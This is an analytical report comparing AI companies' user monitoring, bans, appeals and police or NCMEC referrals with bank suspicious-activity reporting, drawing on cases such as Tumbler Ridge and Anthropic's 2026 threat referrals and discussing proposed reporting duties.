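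The published numbers are small. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and the others from Anthropic's fourth report on government requests:

| Requests from governments | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of chats | 146 | 2 |
| Other account information | 620 | 20 |
| Emergencies | 28 | 0 |

Anthropic's two requests for content covered eight accounts, an average of four each. If OpenAI's requests had the same average, they covered fewer than 600 accounts, compared with 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025. Governments currently learn far less about people from chatbot companies than from banks.

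But OpenAI itself made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the following three months, which exceeded the number of requests for content it had received from governments. The two counts measure different things, since a request may cover several accounts and a referral may include only part of a chat. Still, requiring a warrant for government requests doesn't protect users whom the company decides to report.

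Police can also ask a company to preserve a user's data while they seek a warrant. OpenAI will do this for 90 days and can extend it for another 90. The court in *Rosenow* approved such requests in a single paragraph. RCFP, a group that defends press freedom, criticized this in *Federal appeals court decides constitutionality of content preservation in one paragraph* and warned that the government could use the ruling to have a reporter's private information copied.

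### Reports that the subject cannot correct

Because SARs are secret, a bank customer cannot correct a mistaken one. The Treasury has exempted its SAR database from the parts of the Privacy Act that let people see and correct federal records about themselves. EU law also restricts people's right to see what a bank has reported about them. The customer can explain an unusual payment only if the bank asks about it before filing, and the bank may not say that it is considering a report.

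The risk of warning a suspect justifies secrecy much less years later, when an investigation has ended or never began. Secrecy also lets errors accumulate. If a bank wrongly reports someone who receives regular payments from a relative abroad, the next payment can lead to another report, and some banks close accounts after a set number of SARs. The customer and the relative could explain the payments, but they aren't told about the reports.

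AI companies have no general secrecy rule to follow, and OpenAI's users can at least appeal a ban. But OpenAI's promise to notify users covers government demands, not its own referrals to the police, so a person might first learn of a referral when officers arrive. A provider might also delete a flagged conversation after two years but keep its safety score for seven. For up to five years, it would then hold a record that the user seemed dangerous without the text that could show otherwise.

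Companies could tell users about a referral after a delay. American wiretap law generally requires notice to the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. A similar rule for referrals would give police time to act and let people who had done nothing wrong ask the company to correct its records.

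## What AI companies' published figures show

AI companies' published figures show that their monitoring catches some real offenders, but outsiders can't work out from them how many innocent users the companies ban or how many offenders they miss. Anthropic releases the most useful counts of bans and appeals. Companies' reports of child sexual abuse material show how such reports can affect the people who have to read them.

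### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic updates its counts every six months. The table combines the figures from Anthropic (February 2025), Anthropic (August 2025), Anthropic (January 2026) and Anthropic (July 2026). The percentages are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

| | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
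| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026, and the company published no explanation with the figures. It may have gained users, enforced its regional limits more strictly, or removed large networks of automated accounts. The rise can't be explained by Anthropic's earlier decision to add breaches of its terms of service and regional limits to its stated reasons for bans, which had covered only breaches of its usage policy. The 1.45 million bans reported for late 2025 were already described in the broader terms.

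The share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed. It should have fallen if most of the extra bans had hit automated accounts, unless the operators appealed in bulk. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Compared with the previous half-year, Anthropic received 346,000 more appeals and reversed about 40,000 more bans, equal to nearly 12% of the additional appeals. The simplest explanation is that the new bans were less accurate, although Anthropic may instead have become more willing to give people a second chance.

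Anthropic's figures leave the share of bans that were wrong very uncertain. It would be 0.37% if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. It would be 10.6% if the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned and its reviewers made no mistakes. With 11.4 million bans, those percentages would mean 42,000 and 1.2 million wrongful bans.

People who appeal are probably not typical of banned users. A scammer may open another account instead of appealing, and so may an innocent person who has lost a free one. Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. Such delays also distort the success rate, because Anthropic may receive an appeal in June and decide it in July, after the reporting period has ended. The reviewers work for the company that imposed the ban, and they can wrongly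 reject or grant an appeal.

The total also combines very different kinds of bans. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country breaks the rules but may not be misusing the chatbot. Suppose 10 million of the bans enforced regional limits and 1% of those were mistakes, while 20% of the other 1.4 million were mistakes. The overall error rate would be about 3%, which would be a poor measure of the accuracy of bans for misuse.

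Reviewers from outside a company may disagree with its decisions far more often than its own staff do. The Appeals Centre Europe hears complaints from users of Facebook, TikTok and other social media. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the centre overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so cases. About two-thirds of the overturned decisions were default rulings for the user. In the other third, the centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform. If the remaining cases were all upheld after a review, the centre disagreed with the platforms in about half of the cases it reviewed.

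People choose whether to complain to the centre, so this figure isn't the platforms' overall error rate either. It also depends on whether the centre can get the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are still "unable or unwilling" to provide the content. An outside reviewer of chatbot bans would have the same problem and would also need to read private conversations.

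Anthropic has a financial reason not to ban too many paying customers. *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The figure suggests that rule-breaking in the broad sense is fairly common, although the share of users who break the rules may be different, since one large business can pay as much as thousands of individual subscribers.

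### Reports of child sexual abuse material

AI companies send reports of this material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline passes them to the police. Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026:

- 12,614 came from hash matches with known illegal images.
- 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued yet.
- 193 concerned other offenses, such as grooming and trafficking.

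These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not account for the remaining 254. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the same period, more than eight times as many, but its page doesn't break them down by detection method. The difference in totals could reflect the number of users, how many of them upload images, or how thoroughly each company searches.

The 126,597 reports could also involve far fewer people. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that it files further reports when it learns more about a serious case.

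A rise over time is also hard to interpret, because better detection increases the number of reports even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Anthropic reported 421, 613 and 5,005 pieces of content in the three half-years before 2026. In early 2025 it described only hash matching, and by January 2026 it was also using classifiers. But hash matching produced most of the 2026 reports, so the classifiers explain only a small part of the growth. OpenAI's reports rose from 75,027 to 126,597 in a year. The earlier figure was already 80 times that of a similar period in 2024, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025).

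### What volume does to the receiver

Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarizes a 2024 study based on 66 interviews with people in tech companies, law enforcement and civil society. Many of them considered the CyberTipline enormously valuable because it leads to the rescue of children and the arrest of abusers. But police officers had more reports than they could handle and no good way to choose between them. An officer might have two reports that each describe a person who uploaded one illegal image, with no way to tell from them which investigation would lead nowhere and which would lead to a child the uploader was abusing.

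Some of the causes were mundane. Companies left fields on the reporting form blank because executives would not assign engineers to the job, or because new staff didn't know which details the police needed. Other companies failed to mark widely shared images as memes, so officers spent time closing cases that had no prospect of leading to an abuser. At the time, companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and they had often deleted it before an officer asked for more information.

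The law made this harder to fix. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. The ruling made NCMEC reluctant even to put best practices in writing, because courts might then treat the companies' searches as government searches. A similar clearinghouse for chatbot misuse could face the same problem.

#### Amazon's million false reports

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train AI models. It reported 1,098,047 images and videos to NCMEC as possible child sexual abuse material. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6%. The reported files came from training data, and Amazon accused no customer, but the reports went to the same tipline as reports about users.

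Amazon's figures are a real example of the base-rate problem. If Amazon scanned two billion items, it wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800 harmless ones, and if it scanned more, the rate was even lower. Yet only 0.4% of the flagged items were confirmed as abuse material, because such material made up less than one in 450,000 of the items scanned.

Amazon detected the material by hash matching, which is normally very reliable. A strict setting accepts only exact or nearly exact copies of known images, while a looser one catches more altered copies but also flags harmless images that look similar. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything (republished in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). That makes sense for cleaning training data, since a company loses little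 by discarding a harmless picture, but much less sense for deciding what to report. Amazon reported everything it discarded, which looks a lot like the defensive reporting that Takáts's model predicts for banks.

NCMEC told Congress that none of the million reports was any use to the police, because they included no location or suspect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Even the 4,376 genuine finds were therefore useless until Amazon supplied web addresses.

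The number of reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single box labeled "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from AI-generated images to old photographs in training data. In July 2025, The New York Times described 485,000 such reports from the first half of the year as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. But Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that 380,000 of them came from Amazon and involved no AI-generated material. The misunderstanding lasted six months, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated it. AI-generated abuse images are still a real problem, since NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate them.

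#### Other AI companies' reports

Companies other than Amazon also filed weak reports. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) covers about 330,000 other AI-related reports from 2025. About 133,000 of them (40%) contained too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI. More than 90% of the roughly 135,000 reports from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were at first unusable because they had so little information about the user. xAI later resubmitted all of them with more detail.

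NCMEC also names companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the likely location in more than half of them. The list includes xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This is modest evidence that police can act on more of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, although a report with a location can still be a false alarm.

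Public criticism seems to have improved companies' reports. In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, including Amazon and xAI. By August, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight were sending better reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it files a report, and xAI includes names and email addresses in its reports.

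Grassley's office has an interest in presenting the inquiry as a success, and Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. The changes don't show that the police have caught more offenders. But the changes were specific and quick, and they came after NCMEC told each company what was wrong with its reports. FinCEN gives banks much less feedback of this kind.

### Threat reports as evidence of real misuse

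OpenAI and Anthropic also publish case studies of offenders they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. CyberScoop (2026) reports that these operations include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed software exploits. OpenAI banned accounts that posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials to commit crimes, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*. It also banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used it in a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister.

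These cases are good evidence that monitoring finds real and sometimes serious misuse. The companies select and describe the cases themselves, but the details are hard to explain as innocent use. Banks must keep their reports secret, so they rarely publish comparable cases.

However, a list of successes can't show recall, because it leaves out the offenders the company missed. If a company describes 30 operations, there might have been 35 in total or 3,000. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so its list can't show what most misuse looks like either.

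Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It involved illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may be keeping other offenders away, but the report would look the same if offenders were using these models and Anthropic had failed to notice.

Serious cases probably make up a tiny part of the published ban totals. For a study of how attackers use AI, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules. It banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025. Even if there were ten times as many cybersecurity bans as the study covered, they would be only about 0.4% of that total. Anthropic could therefore become much better or worse at catching hackers without visibly changing its total number of bans.

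### Comparisons with other companies

The companies' figures are difficult to compare. OpenAI's transparency page has no worldwide total of bans or appeals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies data on users in the European Union, but OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so readers can't tell how many people lost access and how many only received a warning. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) leaves out the parts of Claude that the Act doesn't cover.

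Google does not say how many of its reports to NCMEC involve AI. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, but it also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so readers can learn little about its chatbot from the total. Both companies told Bloomberg that they try to distinguish the reports that come from their AI work, which helps NCMEC but not the public.

Some social media companies publish an error rate. TikTok (2025) reports that it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025 and that its moderation was 99.2% accurate. If this is the share of removals that were correct, about 220,000 were mistakes. TikTok calculated the rate itself, but an AI company that published an equivalent figure for bans would still tell its users more than Anthropic does now.

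### The figures outsiders would need

AI companies could publish most of the missing figures without identifying any user:

- **Bans by reason**, with separate appeal results for each, so that bans for violence or hacking are not lost among bans for using the service from the wrong country.
- **The number of active users**, without which nobody can calculate the share of innocent users whom a company bans.
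- **The error rate in a random sample of bans**, as judged by outside reviewers and including people who never appealed. If reviewers found 50 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 6%.
- **The results of reports to the authorities**, including how many the police could use and how many people they cleared. This applies to NCMEC reports as well as to police referrals, for which OpenAI publishes only a total.
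- **Finds by others**, meaning offenders whom the police, journalists or security researchers discovered without the company's help, and the share of them whose accounts the company had already flagged.

The last figure would give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose the police catch 40 fraudsters who used a chatbot to write their scams, and the company had already flagged 30 of them. The company's recall for this kind of offender would be about 75%. The estimate would probably be too high, because criminals careless enough for the police to catch are likely easier for the company to catch too.

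## Police referrals by AI companies, case by case

AI companies publish so little about the people they report to the police that outsiders have to rely mostly on individual cases. In the best-documented case, OpenAI decided not to report someone.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a law student's article on online threats, cites press reports that about a dozen employees then read the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The user got around the ban with a second account. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people, five of them students, and injured 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

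OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision 16 days later in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold at the time. The company had since loosened its criteria, so a case could qualify even if the user never mentioned a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to police under the new criteria. She also admitted that OpenAI had discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, despite having a system to catch banned users who return.

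The threshold may have been a bigger problem than the reviewers' judgment. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so the reviewers could have been right that nothing was imminent. But OpenAI's public standard still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, and O'Leary did not explain how the account would now meet it. OpenAI also already knew about the attack when it said it would refer the account. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 file with those of other banned users and have reviewers who don't recognize the case apply the new criteria. The number of other users they also referred would matter a great deal.

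According to O'Leary, OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", presumably before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts the company had banned under the old criteria. If OpenAI had reviewed them, it might have referred this one in time.

### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), this is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court. Families of victims filed seven in April, and another 30 plaintiffs sued at the start of September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes the 30 as witnesses to the shooting. The province's premier, David Eby, said they had sued because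 OpenAI walked away from mediation.

| | What OpenAI admits | What British Columbia alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The decision in June 2025 | Staff reviewed the account and found that it did not meet the threshold for a referral | Reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but leaders declined |
| The second account | OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed it | OpenAI negligently supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had cut off for violent misuse |
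| ChatGPT's role | The letter does not discuss it | By continuing to supply ChatGPT, OpenAI knowingly gave the attacker substantial help |

The two accounts of the June decision are compatible. Some reviewers could have recommended a referral, and their managers could then have decided that the case did not meet the threshold. The province has not yet seen the chat logs and plans to amend its complaint when it does.

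The main legal claim rests on *Tarasoff*, a California case from 1976. A patient told a psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of such a threat. Whether this duty extends to an AI company is an open question. A therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had only a stranger's text. California also limits the therapist's duty to threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the Tumbler Ridge chats may not have named one.

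*Tarasoff* also shows that a referral may not prevent harm. The therapist had alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient, found him rational and let him go.

As of September 22, no court had tested any of the claims, and OpenAI had not responded to their substance. OpenAI argues the cases belong in British Columbia.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made 200-odd referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day. If ChatGPT has a billion users, the company reported roughly one in five million of them. That is still far below the scale on which banks report their customers.

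Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many the company had made in earlier quarters. Without a figure for an earlier quarter, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals.

OpenAI said that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories as support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about an arrest in Brazil. Two cases out of more than 200 would be weak evidence even if both were clear successes. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or their outcomes.

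### Disputed and mistaken reports

The Brazilian case is not a clear success. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested him and accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The arrest was therefore around June 20, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter that its figure covers.

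The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, it is a serious omission, because a court needs both sides of the conversation to judge what he meant. The replies could show that he was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that the chatbot had steered the conversation towards violence. They could also strengthen the case against him.

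The farmer's case is disputed, because nobody has shown that he is innocent. Google made a clear mistake in a case that The New York Times reported in 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone automatically copied the photos to his Google account. Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse material, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photographs, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account. The investigator had trouble telling him that he had been cleared, because he had lost his email address and phone number along with the account.

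Google's software correctly identified what the picture showed but was wrong about why the father had taken it. A human reviewer who saw only the picture could easily have made the same mistake. The police correctly concluded that the father was innocent, but only after searching through much of his private life.

### Anthropic's referrals in late 2026

At least three of Anthropic's referrals became public between August and December 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the earliest, based on reporting by The San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. As of September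 4, the police had not arrested him.

The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported in September was charged with a felony. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details from the arrest report and local news. On September 26 she wrote that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and reported her. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings, and the court set her arraignment for November 2.

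That law covers threats written where another person may see them, so the case could depend on whether a chat with Claude counts. Anthropic's monitoring might help the prosecution, since it is the reason another person saw the messages.

The most recent case began on November 24, when a South Korean man in his 40s became angry at Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which alerted South Korean police. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that police told the news agency AFP they went to his home on December 2 to look for explosives or "other hazardous materials", with a special operations unit on standby. According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), they found nothing dangerous and decided he posed no concrete risk. He said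 he had cursed at the AI "as a joke". The authorities were still considering whether he had committed a crime.

The San Francisco police didn't hear about one of the threats against Anthropic for more than three days, and eight days passed before officers reached the man in South Korea who made the other. The Korean case presumably took longer partly because the information had to pass between two countries' police forces. If either man had meant what he wrote, he would have had plenty of time to act.

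These cases are not enough to show that Anthropic is quickest to report threats against itself. Journalists are more likely to write about a threat to a famous company, so referrals about other people may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic does have a motive to report threats against itself faster, and it knows its own offices and staff better than it knows a stranger's intended victims.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not said publicly who makes these decisions, how quickly, or by what threshold. Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share data when "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". As written, this is broader than OpenAI's standard, because it includes property and does not mention imminence. But the policy only describes what Anthropic may do, and the company could be applying a much stricter test in practice.

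### Similar accounts that led to nothing

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a company flagged a future killer, had people read the messages and still did not call the police. In the Google case, a company reported an innocent parent. Each case proves that a particular kind of failure happens, but neither shows how often it does.

To judge whether OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account to the police, we need to know how many other accounts looked just as worrying in June 2025. If there were 20, including the attacker's, most people would probably want OpenAI to have reported them all. If there were 2,000, the same policy would have meant reporting 1,999 people who never attacked anyone. The attacker's messages would be identical in either case, so reading them more closely can't settle which policy was right. OpenAI could count similar accounts in its own records, but it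 has not published a count.

People who know about the attack will also tend to see its warning signs as more obvious than they were. The plaintiffs' lawyers will show a jury one conversation that the reviewers had to judge among many others. A referral in June 2025 might not have saved anyone, since the police would have had to find enough evidence to act on and then keep watch for eight months.

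The same caution applies to cases where nothing happened. Police found no explosives in Namyangju, but a company that reads a bomb threat can't search the man's home before deciding whether to report him. A police visit may occasionally stop someone who would otherwise have gone ahead, and that case will look just like a false alarm. It is fairest to judge a referral by what the company knew at the time, but the full chats in most of these cases are not public.

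### Should the law require companies to report threats?

Canadian privacy law, like American law, lets a company disclose a user's data in an emergency but does not require it to. According to Van Dort, OpenAI therefore broke no reporting law in either country when it did not alert police.

She proposes a duty modeled on the American rules for child sexual abuse material. Companies would have to send serious threats flagged by their algorithms to a tipline, where a body of experts would decide which ones the police should see. The companies would not have to search for threats. The existing rules on abuse material carry fines of up to $850,000 for the largest providers.

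The case for this is fairly strong. Each company currently sets its own threshold and can change it without telling anyone. Its staff may have no training in assessing threats, and it has commercial reasons to avoid scandals and to avoid annoying users. A shared panel of experts could apply one standard and learn from the results. There is precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires online platforms to tell the authorities promptly about suspected threats to people's lives.

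One argument against it, which OpenAI has raised, is that police will visit people who have done nothing illegal, and some of those visits will go badly. Van Dort accepts this risk but thinks that screening by experts would reduce it. But the experts might be overwhelmed. If companies had to forward whatever their software flags, the detector in the earlier chatbot example would report about a million innocent people to the tipline, and the companies would have no reason to filter them out first. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children already has trouble with weak reports, even though illegal images are much easier to identify than violent intentions.

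Lawmakers could avoid a flood of reports by requiring companies to report only credible and imminent threats. But OpenAI was using roughly that threshold in June 2025, when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account, so a duty that narrow might have made no difference in the case that inspired it. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not resolve cases like this one.

A duty to report could also discourage people from confiding in anyone. After *Tarasoff*, some American states required therapists to warn potential victims and others did not. The economist Griffin Edwards compared them in 2014 and estimated that the requirement increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided asking about violence. The figure is very uncertain, because it comes from a single study and murder rates differ between states for many reasons,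 but it is a reason to doubt that more warnings always make people safer.

*BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said the case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" when the province sued. She has also proposed changes to Canada's Criminal Code "to ensure a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions" (Sharma). Punishing people after an attack would put pressure on companies, but it would not set a standard for when they should call the police.

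Courts may create a duty before legislators do. British Columbia passed special laws to support its lawsuits against tobacco and opioid companies, but its case against OpenAI relies on existing California common law.

### Do lawsuits encourage defensive reporting?

In the crying-wolf model, a bank reports a customer when the expected fine for not reporting exceeds the cost of a report. Damages could give AI companies the same incentive. Suppose a missed mass shooting costs an AI company $200 million in damages and legal fees, and a referral costs $10,000 in staff time. The company would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of carrying out such an attack. If one in 2,000 worrying accounts belongs to a future killer, the company would report all 2,000 accounts.

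In one respect, AI companies have more reason than banks to report defensively. Money laundering that a bank misses usually stays hidden, but after a mass shooting the police search the attacker's phone, so a company that ignored a flag should expect the public to find out. Reporting an innocent user also carries little legal risk, because American law protects emergency disclosures made in good faith.

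However, lawsuits also give AI companies a reason to stop monitoring, an option banks don't have because regulators require them to monitor. Several of the claims against OpenAI depend on what its monitoring found. The failure-to-warn claim relies on the reviewers' concerns, and the claim that OpenAI aided the attack requires actual knowledge. The plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. A company that never read its users' chats or promised to look for threats would be harder to sue on these grounds. The claim that ChatGPT's design was defective would still apply to a company that did no monitoring, but courts may not accept it. If the plaintiffs win mainly because OpenAI monitored its users, smaller companies may decide not to monitor theirs.

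So far there is little evidence of either effect. OpenAI has loosened its criteria, but it apparently began doing so before the attack happened and well before anyone sued over the attack. Three of Anthropic's referrals became public within a few months of the first lawsuits. Fear of liability could explain that, but so could more users, better detection, or more interest from journalists.

Quarterly referral counts would help if companies also published the share of referrals that the police considered dangerous. Defensive reporting should raise the number of referrals and lower that share. If the number rose and the share held steady, the company would probably be finding more of the people it should report. Internal emails disclosed in the lawsuits may also show whether reviewers now refer cases they don't think warrant a referral.

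OpenAI could run a more direct test by applying its old criteria to its recent referrals. Suppose 50 of 200 people referred would have met the old criteria and the other 150 met only the new ones. If the police judged 25 of the 50 to be dangerous but only 3 of the 150, loosening the criteria would have led OpenAI to report 50 additional people for every additional dangerous person it found. That might be worthwhile if the three were planning mass shootings, but much less so if the police only thought they were likely to start a fight.

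## Reforms and pilot programmes in banking and their AI counterparts

Regulators and banks have tried four main remedies for the weaknesses of bank monitoring. They have changed what regulators punish, given banks more feedback on their reports, let companies share what they know, and adjusted identity checks. Few of these reforms came with a test that could show whether they worked, but AI companies can still learn from their design.

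### Judging a bank's whole program

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would make it harder to punish a bank for small mistakes. The rule separates a bank's duty to *establish* a program from its duty to *maintain* it (FinCEN, 2026). A bank establishes a program by assessing its risks, writing policies to match, training staff, arranging independent tests and putting someone in the United States in charge. It maintains the program by carrying it out "in all material respects". Regulators could still act against any bank that failed to establish a program. If a bank had established one properly, only "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out would justify an enforcement action or a serious supervisory action. Regulators using powers delegated by FinCEN would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of a serious supervisory action and consider its views.

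FinCEN describes this as a move from technical compliance to effectiveness. But the 2026 proposal counts a program as effective if the bank has established and maintained it as the rules require. In 2020, FinCEN considered a definition that also required a program to give the authorities highly useful information. A bank could probably meet the 2026 definition without showing that any of its reports had helped an investigator.

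Three of the four federal regulators of banks and credit unions made matching proposals in April. The Federal Reserve followed on July 7, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). All of these were still proposals in late October.

The regulators' October 2025 guidance on suspicious activity reports (SARs) already applies. It relaxes the treatment of possible structuring and states that banks don't have to run a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued, or document every decision not to file. Fewer reviews should mean fewer repeat reports on innocent customers whose unusual payments are regular. But a bank that doesn't record why it dismissed an alert can't check later whether it was right, and it loses examples that could help train a better detector.

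The proposed rule could reduce defensive reporting. Suppose a report costs a bank $1,000, and deciding not to file carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $2,000, so the bank files. If the rule cut the chance to 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty would be $500 and the bank would not file.

The same change would give banks less reason to look for real launderers, which is the main concern about weaker enforcement. A regulator that finds one serious lapse might have to wait for a pattern before acting, and the Treasury could argue for leniency through FinCEN. FinCEN warns banks against "paper programs" that look compliant but achieve little. It also still imposes large penalties. In August 2026, it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act. But that case involved willful violations by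 a firm that FinCEN had punished before, so it is weak evidence of how regulators will treat banks that are merely careless.

FinCEN also hopes that the rule will discourage banks from dropping whole classes of customers. In the earlier example, the small money transfer firm earned its bank $1,000 a year after checks but carried an expected penalty of $5,000. The bank would keep the account only if the chance of a penalty fell by more than 80%. The rule also directs banks to move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers, and banks usually class transfer firms as higher-risk. If the extra attention raised the cost of checks by more than $1,000 a year, the bank would drop the firm even if it faced no penalty. Low-risk customers would presumably gain some privacy, because banks would look at them less closely.

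For AI companies, the equivalent would be a law requiring regulators to judge the whole monitoring system and not penalize a company for a single missed attacker. This would weaken the incentive to report every user who has a worrying chat. The law would also need a better definition of "effective" than FinCEN's. AI companies are easier to test than banks. Examiners could open 100 accounts that imitate fraudsters and 10,000 that discuss fraud innocently, for example as novelists or bank staff. If the company flagged 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, its recall would be about 80% and its false positive rate 0.2%. The test would cover only the kinds of fraud the examiners thought of, but it would not require anyone to read a real user's conversations.

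### Telling banks which reports helped

The local teams of American investigators who review SARs choose which ones to pursue, but banks do not routinely learn what they decided. FinCEN offers more general feedback. In fiscal 2024, it held 14 meetings of FinCEN Exchange, its forum for banks and investigators. It also gives awards for cases that made good use of bank reports. According to FinCEN, the 37 cases nominated that year drew on 8,582 filings from 339 institutions and led to 178 convictions. The awards show banks what a useful report looks like, but they do not identify useless reports, which banks also need to know about.

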